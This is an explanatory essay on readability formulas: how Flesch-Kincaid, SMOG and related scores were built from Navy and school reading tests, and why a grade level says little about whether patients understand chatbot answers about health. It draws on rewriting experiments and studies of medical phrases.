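# Can readability formulas tell us whether AI answers are understood?

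## What readability formulas count and what understanding means

A readability formula estimates how hard a text is to read from countable features, chiefly the length of its words and sentences. Most formulas give a grade level, the US school year that a reader should have reached. Grade 6 corresponds to age eleven or twelve, and grade 12 is the last year of high school. American educators began building these formulas in the 1920s to match books to pupils, and newspapers, the armed forces and insurance regulators later adopted them. Since 2023 researchers have also applied them to AI chatbots' answers, mainly about health. *Quantifying Readability in Chatbot-Generated Medical Texts Using Classical Linguistic Indices* (2026) reviews 140 such studies. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level appears in it 117 times, and most of the chatbot text scored at the level of secondary school or the first years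 of university.

Sriram, Bajaj and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Readability and Content Quality of Online Patient Education Materials*, had ChatGPT write patient guides to breast cancer surgery. The guides' median reading level was grade 10.0. It fell to 5.8 when they added the instruction "Write the guide like I am in sixth grade", meeting the sixth-grade level US medical bodies recommend. They concluded that ChatGPT may improve patients' comprehension, but no patient read the guides. Shafau, Wahl and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Adherence to Targeted 5th-Grade Readability Standards*, found a similar drop with three chatbots, from nearly grade 12 to between 5.3 and 7.7.

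The grade describes the text. Whether we can also learn anything about readers from a drop like that depends on what the formula counts and what "understand" means.

### Inside the formulas

Seven formulas account for most of the published scores.

| Formula | Equation | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease | 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word) | Words, sentences, syllables; higher means easier |
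| Flesch-Kincaid grade level | 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59 | Words, sentences, syllables |
| SMOG | 1.043 × √(polysyllables × 30 ÷ sentences) + 3.1291 | Words of three or more syllables, sentences |
| Gunning Fog | 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of complex words) | Words, sentences, words of three or more syllables |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.0588 × (letters per 100 words) − 0.296 × (sentences per 100 words) − 15.8 | Letters, words, sentences |
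| Automated Readability Index | 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43 | Characters, words, sentences |
| Dale-Chall | 0.1579 × (percentage of difficult words) + 0.0496 × (words per sentence), plus 3.6365 if more than 5% of words are difficult | Words missing from a list that most fourth-graders know, words, sentences |

Each equation combines a measure of sentences with a measure of words, and researchers set the constants by fitting the equations to readers' scores on comprehension tests. *SMOG Grading* (McLaughlin, 1969) gives the usual reasoning. Long words tend to be precise, so readers work harder to pin down their meaning, and long sentences nearly always have complicated grammar, which readers must hold in memory until the parts fit together. Word and sentence length are only signs of difficulty, but a clerk could count them easily, which mattered a great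 deal before computers. For the Automated Readability Index, a modified typewriter collected the counts while the typist worked.

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level rises by 3.9 if the average sentence gets ten words longer, and by about 1.2 if every tenth word gains a syllable.

Flesch Reading Ease uses the same two counts but weights them differently. One extra syllable per word lowers its score as much as 83 extra words per sentence, while in Flesch-Kincaid it raises the grade as much as 30 extra words per sentence. The two formulas can therefore rank the same texts in opposite orders, as they did in the breast surgery study. Existing web pages scored as easier to read than ChatGPT's ordinary guides on Flesch Reading Ease (51.2 to 42.9) but slightly harder on Flesch-Kincaid (grade 10.8 to 10.0), though the Flesch-Kincaid gap is small enough to be chance.

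The choice of formula also matters for anyone aiming at a target grade. ChatGPT's simplified guides scored 5.8 by Flesch-Kincaid, 6.5 by SMOG, 7.9 by Gunning Fog and 11.1 by Coleman-Liau. In *Evaluation of large language models for ICI-related liver injury*, a study of chatbot answers about a side effect of cancer drugs, ChatGPT's answers had a median grade of 13.5 by SMOG and 21.3 by Coleman-Liau, which is above any school grade.

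None of the equations has a term for meaning. Shuffling the words inside each sentence leaves every score the same. *A study of the match between the stylistic difficulty of technical documents* states that formulas predict the difficulty that comes from writing style, not from content, organization or format.

### "Your nodes are positive"

Suppose a patient has had surgery for cancer and the doctor reports, "Your nodes are positive." The sentence has 4 words and 6 syllables (three of them in "positive"), so the Flesch-Kincaid grade is

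0.39 × 4 + 11.8 × (6 ÷ 4) − 15.59 = 1.56 + 17.70 − 15.59 = 3.67

or about grade 3.7. A plainer version is "The cancer has spread to your lymph nodes", with 8 words and 9 syllables:

0.39 × 8 + 11.8 × (9 ÷ 8) − 15.59 = 3.12 + 13.28 − 15.59 = 0.81

or about grade 0.8. By this formula a nine-year-old could manage either sentence. It does put them in the right order, but only because "positive" is a long word. Change it to "negative", which has the same number of syllables and letters, and the grade stays at 3.7 while the news turns from bad to good.

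Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, asked 215 adults without medical training at the Minnesota State Fair what the first sentence meant. People could answer that they were clear of cancer, that the cancer had spread, that it had not spread, or that they didn't know. The right answer was chosen by 143 of them, or 67%. (The abstract swaps this count with that of another phrase; the full results give the correct count.) In an earlier British survey of 105 adults, the figure was 43%. Neither figure shows how many people would have understood the plainer version, which the Minnesota survey did not test as a phrase.

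It did include a dozen others, though, and scoring some of them by Flesch-Kincaid gives a strange picture.

| Phrase | Words | Syllables | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Understood correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have you been febrile? | 4 | 5 | 0.7 | 9% |
| Your nodes are positive. | 4 | 6 | 3.7 | 67% |
| You will need to be NPO at 8 am. | 9 | 12 | 3.7 | 11% |
| You are to have nothing by mouth after 4 pm. | 10 | 13 | 3.7 | 75% |
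| The findings on the x-ray were quite impressive. | 8 | 12 | 5.2 | 20% |
| Your blood culture was negative. | 5 | 8 | 5.2 | 87% |
| I am concerned the patient has an occult infection. | 9 | 14 | 6.3 | 2% |
| Your chest x-ray was unremarkable. | 5 | 10 | 10.0 | 80% |

The two NPO rows are the clearest example. "NPO" is hospital shorthand for "nothing by mouth", so both sentences give the same kind of instruction. If the abbreviations are read aloud letter by letter, the grades are identical, yet nearly seven times as many people understood one sentence as the other. "Febrile" means feverish and has two syllables. "Occult" here means hidden, but more people thought the phrase had something to do with a curse than understood it correctly.

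This is not a fair test of the formulas. Gotlieb and colleagues picked many of the phrases because ordinary words in them have a special medical sense, which is where counting letters and syllables should fail. The formulas are also meant for passages. McLaughlin wanted thirty sentences for a SMOG grade and found that smaller samples predicted far worse. The results can be silly on a phrase of four words. Gunning Fog puts "Your nodes are positive" at grade 11.6 because one word in four has three syllables. The question formats also differed. People had to explain "febrile" in their own words but only had to say whether an "unremarkable" x-ray was good or bad news.

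The formula also ranks one pair of sentences correctly. "Your blood culture was negative" scores 5.2, and 87% understood it, while a longer, plainer sentence saying that the blood tests had found no infection scores 3.6, and 97% understood it.

Still, a longer passage would not help the patient with positive nodes. In a 300-word answer, that sentence would barely change the average score, but the patient would still have to understand it to learn the fact they most need. The volunteers also probably understood more than the general public would, since about 65% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with about 35% of Americans.

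### Four things a reader may achieve

So far, "understood" has meant that somebody got the gist. That is only one of several things a reader can do with a text, and in practice a reader may manage one but not another. One example is the instruction to have nothing by mouth after 4 pm.

Recall means being able to repeat the sentence an hour later, which a patient can do without understanding it. Getting the main point means knowing that the sentence rules out food and drink, and a quarter of the people at the fair failed at that. Drawing a correct inference means working out something the sentence leaves unsaid, for instance that it rules out a coffee at five o'clock. Acting correctly means arriving at the hospital with an empty stomach. A patient can understand the ban and still decide that coffee is fine, or work everything out and then forget. A patient who understood nothing may still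 act correctly because a nurse took their food away.

Researchers rarely measure all four, and which one they measure depends largely on the test they choose. In a cloze test, readers try to fill in words removed from a passage at regular intervals. In a multiple-choice comprehension test, they answer questions about a passage by picking from a fixed set of answers. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025), for example, people read a paragraph and then answered one question on a new screen, without being able to return to the text.

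Both tests can misjudge understanding. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, the US Navy report that introduced Flesch-Kincaid, removed every fifth word and accepted only the exact word, allowing for small misspellings. A sailor who wrote a good synonym got no credit. Someone who has spent time around hospitals might also complete "Your nodes are ___" without knowing what it means.

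People can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by guessing. The nodes question had three options besides "don't know", so if everyone who was unsure had guessed at random, 67% correct would mean that only about half knew the answer. Some of them surely chose "don't know" instead, so the true share is between about half and 67%.

Measuring recall and action requires other methods. To check his polysyllable count, McLaughlin had 64 university students read eight 1,000-word magazine passages and then say everything they remembered, and he scored how many of ten main ideas they mentioned. He then divided by reading time, so his figure mixes memory with speed. For action, the Navy report cites an Air Force study that traced many costly errors to hard-to-read instructions in manuals and found that mistakes increased with the difficulty of the text. This is about the best kind of evidence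 a formula could have, because it concerns what people did. But it comes from Air Force personnel following manuals, and their situation is very different from that of a frightened patient reading a chatbot's answer.

### Proxy and validity

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what we care about. Grade level is a proxy for comprehension, much as a thermometer reading is a proxy for illness. Proxies are not wrong in themselves, and running a formula on ten thousand answers is free, whereas testing readers takes weeks and money.

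Validity is the degree to which a measure supports a conclusion drawn from it, so the same measure can be valid for one conclusion and not for another. Flesch-Kincaid is valid for showing that one set of answers has shorter words and sentences than another. Using it to sort schoolbooks into a rough order of difficulty requires more evidence, but that use is close to what the early formulas were made for. Concluding that patients will understand a particular answer about their cancer requires far more evidence than the score alone can provide.

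Many researchers who use readability formulas accept that the scores don't measure comprehension, but still draw conclusions about it from them. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored GPT-4o's and Claude 3.7's explanations of diagnoses at roughly grades 9 to 13. They call readability a useful proxy that "cannot be directly equated with comprehension", yet describe the explanations as overly complex for patients. *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* acknowledges the same limit, then argues that agreement across several formulas still points to a barrier.

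That last argument is weaker than it looks. Agreement between formulas does rule out a quirk of one equation, but the formulas agree largely because they share the same inputs. In the Navy study, the three revised formulas correlated with one another at between 0.80 and 0.90 across eighteen passages. Adding a fourth or fifth formula to a table of chatbot scores therefore adds very little evidence about whether patients understand the answers, because every formula would give "Your nodes are positive" and "Your nodes are negative" the same score.

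## How test scores were turned into grade levels

To set the constants in a readability formula, a researcher tests readers on a set of passages and gives each passage the grade level of the readers who can understand it. The researcher then uses regression, a statistical method for fitting an equation to data, to find the constants that best reproduce those grades from counts of words and sentences. The meaning of "grade 8" therefore depends on who took the tests and what the researcher counted as understanding.

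### Children's lessons

The first formula to predict a school grade was based on which books children liked, without testing whether they understood them. *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas* (Anderson and Davison, 1986) describes how Mabel Vogel and Carleton Washburne built it in 1928. About 37,000 children named books they had read and liked, and Vogel and Washburne gave each of 700 books the average reading-test score of the children who had named it. Their formula matched those averages closely, with a correlation of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match). It could help a librarian guess which books appeal to children of a given reading level, but children may like books they only partly understand.

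Later researchers wanted a test on the text itself, and they found one in a school workbook, William McCall and Lelah Crabbs's *Standard Test Lessons in Reading*, first published in 1925. Each lesson had a short passage, questions about it, and a table showing the average reading grade of pupils at each score. They could use these passages and grades to build formulas without collecting their own data.

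McLaughlin used 390 of the lessons for SMOG in 1969. He had doubts about them but thought nothing better existed. Edgar Dale and Jeanne Chall had already complained of "serious deficiencies" in the lessons as a standard. When McLaughlin telephoned McCall to ask where the grades came from, he learned that each child had done about ten lessons and taken a separate reading test. McCall had then read the published grades off smoothed curves instead of taking them directly from the scores.

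McLaughlin's best-known result is a correlation of 0.71, which equalled the highest anyone had obtained with this material. His simplified SMOG formula has a standard error of about 1.5 grades, so roughly a third of its predictions miss by more than that. The error for a single passage is probably larger, because McLaughlin sorted the lessons by difficulty and averaged them in threes before fitting, which smooths out unusual lessons.

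### Filling in the blanks

A reader's score on questions about a passage depends partly on who wrote the questions. In 1953 Wilson Taylor offered a way around this with the cloze test, in which readers fill in words removed from the passage. In an ordinary fill-in-the-blank exam the teacher removes the words that matter, but Taylor removed words mechanically, so nobody can make a passage look easy by asking easy questions about it. Matuschak explains in his notes *Taylor, W. L. (1953). “Cloze Procedure”* that the name comes from closure, the Gestalt psychologists' term for our habit of seeing a broken circle as whole.

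Hardly anyone restores every missing word in a cloze test, so researchers had to decide what share of the blanks counts as understanding, and they disagreed. Kincaid and colleagues relied on earlier work that equated filling in 35 to 40 percent of the blanks with scoring 75 percent on a multiple-choice test. John Bormuth of the University of Chicago equated the same multiple-choice score with 44 or 45 percent of the blanks. He also found that readers who fill in fewer than 35 percent learn little or nothing from the text, according to Carlson's *Clozing the Readability Gap* (1977).

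If Bormuth was right, the Navy researchers set their pass mark at about the point where learning begins.

### The Navy study

Kincaid and colleagues wanted to refit three existing formulas for Navy use. They started with 23 passages from training manuals, tested them on 30 psychology students, and dropped five as too easy or too hard. The remaining 18 averaged 170 words and covered topics such as pipe repair, laundry, saluting and the weather.

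In September and October 1974, the researchers tested 569 people at four technical schools on two bases and kept the results of 531. Most were recent high school graduates with under six months' service. They averaged 54.7 on the Navy's general classification test, against 54.3 for all enlisted personnel, so they were a good sample of sailors.

Each sailor first took the comprehension section of the Gates-MacGinitie, a standard school reading test, and the researchers converted the score to a grade. A sailor at "grade 9" was an adult who scored like a typical ninth-grader. Each sailor then received nine of the 18 passages with every fifth word missing, or about 34 blanks in a typical passage.

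Each passage had about 265 readers. The researchers grouped them by reading grade and looked for the grade at which half the readers correctly filled in at least 35 percent of the blanks, or about 12 out of 34. If 40 percent of grade 8 readers and 50 percent of grade 9 readers reached that mark, the passage would get a 9.

These measured grades are less reliable than they look. The sailors' reading scores ran from grade 6 to grade 16. If the 265 sailors had been spread evenly over that range, there would have been only about 24 per grade, and in practice there were fewer at the two ends. Even the harder form of the reading test was meant for grades 10 to 12, so scores above grade 12 came from the publisher's conversion tables. Five of the 18 passages were graded between 16.0 and 16.3, at the top of the readers' range, and some of them may be harder than that.

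Finally, the researchers ran the regression on the 18 grades calculated from the 531 sailors' test scores. This gave them the three constants of the Flesch-Kincaid formula.

### How well the formula fits its own passages

A formula's fit is usually summarized by the percentage of variance explained, or the share of the differences between passages that the formula accounts for. The refitted Automated Readability Index explained 54.4 percent. A version of Flesch's formula that counts one-syllable words explained 41.6 percent using word difficulty alone and 57.6 percent with sentence length added. Kincaid and colleagues took this as good reason to keep sentence length, although an earlier Army study using the same method had found that sentence length added almost nothing.

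For Flesch-Kincaid itself, the measured and predicted grades in the report work out at about 56 percent. The individual passages are more informative.

| Passage | Measured grade | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the Navyman | 5.5 | 8.4 | +2.9 |
| When to salute | 5.8 | 9.3 | +3.5 |
| Temporary repairs | 6.9 | 9.7 | +2.8 |
| Personal appearance of petty officers | 7.0 | 7.1 | +0.1 |
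| Operating the globe valve | 7.8 | 8.0 | +0.2 |
| Sea wave observations | 8.9 | 11.7 | +2.8 |
| Truing and dressing the wheel | 8.9 | 10.0 | +1.1 |
| Obtaining water | 9.0 | 8.1 | −0.9 |
| Uniforms of the day | 9.8 | 6.6 | −3.2 |
| Cleaning metals for spray metalizing | 10.8 | 12.5 | +1.7 |
| Washing | 10.9 | 8.2 | −2.7 |
| Operation orders and plans | 11.8 | 13.8 | +2.0 |
| Wind velocity and fog | 12.0 | 11.7 | −0.3 |
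| Distribution and ownership | 16.0 | 12.7 | −3.3 |
| Communiqués | 16.0 | 12.3 | −3.7 |
| Preheating for welding | 16.1 | 16.7 | +0.6 |
| Rope construction | 16.1 | 11.8 | −4.3 |
| General circulation of air currents | 16.3 | 14.7 | −1.6 |

The typical error is about 2.5 grades, measured as the root mean square (the square root of the average squared error). Five passages are off by more than three grades, and only five are within one. Kincaid and colleagues wrote that readability formulas are "only accurate to within one grade level", but their own table shows much larger errors.

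For comparison, giving every passage the average grade of 10.9 would miss by 3.7 grades, so the formula removes about a third of the error. It would normally do worse on new passages, because the researchers fitted it to these ones.

The largest error is on the passage about rope. Many of its words are short, but they include "bull ropes" and "purchase", which here means a tackle for hauling. A sailor with six months' service might well not know either term. The same problem arises with "positive" in "Your nodes are positive".

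Sailors found a manual's passage on saluting much easier than its passage on uniforms (grade 5.8 against 9.8), but the formula rated the saluting passage much harder (9.3 against 6.6). The uniforms passage is largely a list of garments and colors in short words, and a missing item in a list is probably hard to guess. If so, the cloze test, not the formula, caused part of the mismatch.

### Why the formulas disagree by design

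Kincaid and colleagues could have picked a different pass mark, and other researchers did.

| Formula | What readers had to do for the text to count as their grade |
|---|---|
| Dale-Chall | Answer 50% of the questions |
| Flesch Reading Ease | Answer 75% of the questions |
| SMOG | Answer all of the questions |
| Flesch-Kincaid | Half the readers fill in 35% of the blanks |

McLaughlin based SMOG grades on full marks because he argued that complete comprehension has a fixed meaning, whereas what it means to answer half or three-quarters of the questions correctly depends on how hard they are. As a result, SMOG grades are generally about two grades higher than Dale-Chall grades. A hospital that requires sixth-grade leaflets by SMOG is therefore setting a stricter standard than one that requires them by Dale-Chall.

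The grade level that Bormuth's formula gives a passage depends on the pass mark, and he published tables for three pass marks. Carlson works through a passage with 4.8 letters per word and 157 letters per sentence. The same passage is at grade 10.6 if readers need to fill in 35 percent of the blanks, 11.7 at 45 percent, and 12.8 at 55 percent.

The grade levels also depend on the reading test used to grade the readers. Carlson advises subtracting a year from Bormuth's grades because Bormuth used the California Reading Test, which gives scores about a year higher than other tests. Flesch's formula still rested on reading norms from 1925, and children's reading may have changed a good deal since then.

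The refitted formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid, gave the 18 Navy passages grades 1 to 1.5 lower than the originals had. Kincaid and colleagues attributed this partly to the sailors' familiarity with Navy vocabulary, which made the manuals easier for them. If they were right, Flesch-Kincaid still applies the same reduction to every text, including texts about breast surgery for people who have never met the vocabulary.

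### What a grade level claims

A Flesch-Kincaid grade of 9 roughly means that about half of ninth-grade-level readers like the Navy trainees of 1974 would restore at least 35 percent of the words removed from the text. This estimate may be off by two or three grades in either direction.

A ninth-grade reading level is a claim about groups of readers with similar test scores. It doesn't mean that ninth-graders understand the text, or that a particular adult understood it. A 1978 military workshop on reading asked for clearer use of the term "reading grade level" to end what Curran (1980), in *Tri-Service Literacy and Readability*, called "the misunderstanding that currently exists". People still use the term in much the same way.

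The lowest Flesch-Kincaid grade among the 18 passages that Kincaid and colleagues used to fit their line was 6.6. Grades below that need particular care because they are extrapolations. The simplified ChatGPT guides to breast surgery scored in this range.

Anderson and Davison think the whole approach uses the wrong statistics. Researchers average readers by grade before fitting a formula, which hides most of the differences between people. Teachers and librarians then use the formula to pick a book for one child or a small group. A group whose members read at second-grade to sixth-grade level may average fourth grade, but a fourth-grade book will not suit all of them.

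In one of Bormuth's studies, which used texts of very different difficulty, his counts explained 80 to 85 percent of the variance in average scores. Rodriguez and Hansen repeated the study in 1975 with only seventh-graders and texts suitable for them, and the figure fell to between 20 and 40 percent. Anderson and Davison guessed that it would be around 10 percent for the scores of individual readers, but nobody had done that analysis.

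It also fits with what George Klare, a psychologist and a leading expert on readability, told the 1978 workshop. He said the size of a correlation depends heavily on how much the texts and the readers vary. A formula can easily tell a child's first reading book from a physics textbook, but it is much harder to tell which of two leaflets on the same operation is easier to read.

### One formula for every subject

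Kincaid and colleagues fitted a single equation to all 18 passages, whose topics ranged from laundry to air currents. *Does One Size Fit All?* (Mesmer, Hiebert and colleagues, 2021) checked whether that is reasonable, with far more evidence than the Navy's. It used 330 passages that Bormuth had collected in the 1960s from ten school subjects, at every level from first grade to university. About 2,600 pupils in grades 4 to 12 had taken cloze tests on them. Bormuth had made five versions of each test, each with different words deleted, so that every word in a passage was missing from one version.

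The researchers asked whether the link between each count and the pupils' scores changed with the grade or subject of the text. The link for word frequency (how common the words are) did not change with either. The link for word length was steady across grades but differed in literature. Sentence length was the least reliable, and the researchers concluded that its effect on comprehension varied with both grade and subject.

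There is better evidence for differences between grades than between subjects. The estimates of how fast scores fall as sentences get longer are close together for the five subject groups, from −0.28 to −0.37, so the subjects may not differ much. For the grade bands, the estimates range from −0.11 in grades 7 to 9 to −0.33 for university texts.

Sentences in science books get longer from the early grades through high school, but sentences in mathematics books don't get significantly longer. Sentence length is therefore almost no help in telling an easy mathematics text from a hard one.

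High school literature is an example of how a formula can go wrong. In texts for grades 10 to 12, literature had shorter words than news (1.48 syllables against 1.62) and slightly shorter sentences (about 21 words against 23). Any formula using those counts would rate literature as easier. But pupils filled in 26 percent of the blanks in literature and 31 percent in news, a small gap that could be due to chance. Mesmer and colleagues suggest that literature is hard because it uses plain words figuratively, as when John Steinbeck describes air as "raw and wounded".

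Mesmer and colleagues also cite a 2012 comparison of seven systems for rating texts. Most worked best in grades 3 to 5 and got steadily worse through middle and high school, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rate texts for adults. They recommend adjusting the formulas by subject and grade, which computers make easy, but at the time only one system had separate equations for different kinds of text.

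### The case for the formulas

People who defend the formulas know most of this. DuBay (2004) argues in *The Principles of Readability* that the formulas do as well as other widely used psychological measurements, such as reading tests, and that their makers have warned from the start against using them mechanically. He quotes Klare and his colleagues, who said in 1969 that the scores are "better thought of as rough guides than as highly accurate values".

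A rough guide can be useful. Klare told the workshop that formulas predict comprehension scores much better than psychologists can predict success in a job or in school. He also showed that two counts predict those scores nearly as well as a larger set. One formula using only the share of one-syllable words and the number of sentences per 100 words correlated at 0.90 with cloze scores, and at 0.88 when researchers tested it on other material. Adding counts of pronouns and prepositions raised the 0.90 to 0.91.

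Correlations around 0.7 are more typical, and the Navy passages show how well a formula with about that correlation ranks texts by difficulty. Leaving out ties, the 18 passages make 149 pairs. Flesch-Kincaid puts 114 of them, or 77 percent, in the same order as the sailors' test results did, compared with about half expected by chance. It made no mistakes in the 49 pairs whose measured grades were six or more apart. A tool like that would save a lot of time for someone picking the most difficult of a hundred thousand documents for an editor to look at. The errors would be tolerable for that purpose, but not for judging one document for one reader.

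Robert Fishburne, who helped develop the Navy formula, also tested it on new material. He followed 200 trainees through a self-paced technical course and compared four modules with Flesch-Kincaid grades from 9.1 to 12.5. Curran printed the results.

| Flesch-Kincaid grade of module | Errors on first test | Minutes per learning objective |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | 2.66% | 1.94 |
| 10.6 | 5.19% | 2.13 |
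| 11.3 | 10.63% | 4.95 |
| 12.5 | 13.06% | 6.91 |

Errors and study time both rose with the formula's grade level, and the results were much the same with another 100 trainees and four other modules. This is good evidence that the formula can rank training materials.

The trainees' results are poor evidence for treating a text's grade as a cutoff. They read at about a grade 10.5 level on average, yet they answered 87 percent of the questions correctly on the module graded 12.5. They had as much time as they needed, and a motivated reader with time can evidently manage a text two grades above their reading level.

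The modules also covered different material, so the one with the longest words may have taught the hardest topic. Fishburne recognized that his study could not separate the effect of long words from the effect of a hard topic. He recommended rewriting the same passages at several grade levels and testing whether people learned faster from the easier versions.

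## Whether rewriting a text to score better makes it easier to understand

Fishburne was right to ask for a rewriting test, because a formula can predict difficulty well even if the things it counts don't cause it. For example, children with bigger feet read better because they are older, but wearing larger shoes wouldn't improve their reading.

Anderson and Davison suspect that hard words predict poor understanding without being its main cause. They point to an experiment in which Indian and American readers read letters about an Indian wedding and an American one. Each group recalled more of the letter about its own culture. Only two words in the Indian letter, "sari" and "dhoti" (a cloth that men wrap around the waist and legs), would have been new to any of the Americans, and neither mattered much to the story. A quiz on those two words would still have predicted very well who understood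 the letter, because it would have picked out the people who knew about Indian weddings. Changing the words to "dress" and "cloth" would improve the letter's Dale-Chall score, but the Americans would know no more about the ceremony.

Good writing could produce the same pattern. A writer who chooses words carefully probably also takes care with the order of ideas, the examples and the transitions. If those are what help readers, someone who only switches to shorter words will get a better score without making the text much easier to understand.

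By 1980 the US Navy had about 25 million pages of technical manuals and was adding or revising 400,000 pages a year, and military specifications increasingly required a readability score. Two-thirds of the states that demanded clear writing in consumer regulations also required one. These requirements were based on the assumption that a document with a better score would be easier to understand.

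### Rewriting eight passages

Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, tested that assumption on Navy recruits. They took eight passages from the Nelson-Denny, a standard multiple-choice reading test, and wrote three new versions of each.

In the first version, the researchers replaced uncommon words with words from lists of common ones. This changed 26 percent of the content words, and the average length of the changed words fell from 3.18 syllables to 1.84. In the second, they kept the vocabulary but split the sentences into simple ones with no more than two phrases each. The third version combined both changes. They scored everything with Flesch-Kincaid, Gunning Fog and the Fry formula, which also uses syllables and sentence length.

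| Version | Words per sentence | Flesch-Kincaid | Gunning Fog | Fry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 11.1 |
| Simpler words | 22.0 | 10.1 | 12.8 | 8.5 |
| Simpler sentences | 9.8 | 7.3 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| Both | 10.2 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 6.0 |

The rewriting lowered the texts' scores by six grades, from the end of high school to the end of elementary school.

One passage describes Spanish soldiers creeping out of a city at night. In the fully simplified version, "a drizzling rain, which fell without intermission" became "A sprinkling rain added to the darkness. It fell without a break." Some changes are improvements, such as "darkness" for "obscurity", but others lose information. In the original, the soldiers come out onto a causeway, a raised road across water. In the simplified version, they come out onto a highway but still hope to be safe on "the opposite shore", so the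 reader has to guess that the road crosses water.

### Klare's conditions

Earlier attempts to improve comprehension by rewriting had mostly failed. In his 1963 review, Klare found only six controlled studies, and just one, on simpler vocabulary, found a benefit. In 1962 Coleman compared versions of a psychology textbook whose sentences averaged 38.6 and 15.4 words, and the difference in comprehension was only marginally significant. In 1979 Kniffin and colleagues rewrote technical material to four grades below their readers' level and found no effect.

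Klare thought he could explain most of these failures. He argued that rewriting won't show much benefit if the readers are highly motivated, already know the subject or have plenty of time, because they can work their way through a hard text. He also argued that rewriting helps only if it simplifies both words and sentences, and by enough to move the text from above the readers' level to below it.

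He also advised writers to look for familiar, concrete words and direct sentences, then use the score as a check. He warned them not to shorten words and sentences simply because the formula counts them.

Duffy and U'Ren designed their experiments to meet Klare's conditions. The recruits had little reason to care about the passages and were unfamiliar with the topics. The weaker readers read at roughly a grade 8 level, and rewriting lowered the passages from about three grades above that level to two or three below it. These readers should therefore have been the most likely to benefit.

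### Five experiments

In the first experiment, 230 recruits looked at the questions, read each passage at a set pace of 100 words a minute, and then answered. Those who read passages with the original vocabulary got 60.0 percent right, and those who read passages with simpler words got 63.3 percent. The gain is statistically significant but amounts to only about one more correct answer on a 36-question test. Simpler sentences did not help. The weaker readers did slightly worse on the fully simplified passages than on the originals.

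A pace of 100 words a minute is slow, and perhaps anyone could struggle through a hard passage in that time. The second experiment therefore gave 571 recruits just over half as much time, with the passages and questions side by side. Half of them answered none of the last ten questions. Among the weaker readers, simpler words raised the score from 26.0 to 30.7 percent, which is less than two extra correct answers. The versions with only the sentences simplified got the lowest scores, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

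The 26.0 percent score was low mainly because the recruits ran out of time. On the questions they attempted, the weaker and middling readers got 58 percent right with simpler words and 56 percent with the original ones.

People can also often answer multiple-choice questions without reading the passage. For the third experiment, Duffy and U'Ren gave 124 recruits cloze tests, in which readers fill in missing words, on two of the passages with no time limit. This was close to the method used to produce the Flesch-Kincaid formula. The fully simplified versions scored more than six grades lower than the originals, but recruits correctly filled in only 1.5 percentage points more of the blanks, and no difference between versions was statistically significant. Accepting synonyms barely changed the result.

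The cloze experiment had only 31 recruits per version, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. A 1978 master's thesis from Iowa State University, *Effect of writing style as measured by the Flesch Reading Ease formula*, suggests there may be one. It used cloze tests with 34 members of the Iowa National Guard, on four passages and their easier rewrites.

| Passage | Gain in Flesch Reading Ease | Original, blanks filled | Rewrite, blanks filled |
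|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 28 | 45.4% | 56.2% |
| Motivation | 30 | 49.8% | 51.8% |
| Endurance | 12 | 45.2% | 50.3% |
| Leadership | 15 | 43.6% | 52.3% |

All four rewrites did better on the comprehension test, though no single gain was statistically significant. These results are consistent with a real but moderate benefit that a larger study would have detected. But the size of the gain had little to do with how much the readability score improved. The motivation passage had the largest improvement in readability score but the smallest gain on the test. The leadership passage's readability score improved half as much, yet it gained almost nine points on the test.

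### The one case where simpler words helped

The first three experiments put little demand on memory, because readers either knew the questions in advance or had the text in front of them. In the fourth, 244 recruits read each passage without knowing the questions, and answered after the passage was gone. This is called a closed-book test, while a test with the text in view is called open-book.

Duffy and U'Ren report that simpler words raised the weaker readers' performance by 13 percent, enough to matter in practice, while the stronger readers gained almost nothing. Simpler sentences also seemed to help the weaker readers a little, but the effect was not significant.

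The formula would have misled anyone choosing between these versions. Simpler words helped most but lowered the Flesch-Kincaid grade by only 1.4, while simpler sentences lowered it by 4.2 and helped less. Doing both lowered it by 6 grades, and Klare's conditions imply that this version should have worked best, but the weaker readers' scores on it were between their scores on the other two.

Some of the vocabulary gain may come from the questions rather than the passages. Duffy and U'Ren simplified the words in the questions to match the passages, so recruits who got the simpler passages also got easier questions, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

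They explain the gain by saying that simpler words make it easier for a weak reader to organize and store what the text says, which matters only if the reader has to remember it. This fits an earlier experiment by Fass and Schumacher, in which simplifying a text helped readers remember it, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when the experimenters motivated them or told them to study the text more deeply. That result also supports Klare's point about motivation.

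Patients reading about a diagnosis are probably closer to the fourth experiment than to the others. They often don't know which fact they will need, and they may need it days later, when the chatbot is closed. But few people are as motivated as someone who has just received a diagnosis.

### The same formula still predicted difficulty

For their fifth experiment, Duffy and U'Ren reanalyzed the results of the first and fourth, comparing the eight passages with one another within each version. The original passages had Flesch-Kincaid grades from about 8 to nearly 17, and recruits got more questions right on those with lower grades. The correlation between grade and correct answers was −0.70 in the first experiment and −0.57 in the fourth. It was stronger among the fully simplified passages, at −0.77 and −0.84. Only the versions with simpler words showed little relationship, at −0.20 and −0.07.

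This shows that the questions could detect differences in difficulty between passages, so crude questions don't explain the null results. The formula was fairly good at predicting which passages recruits would find hard, but changing a passage to get a better score mostly didn't make it easier. These correlations are rough, since each is based on eight passages. When Entin and Klare did a similar study with university students and another form of the same test, they found a correlation of only 0.10, or 0.41 after allowing for questions that people could answer without reading.

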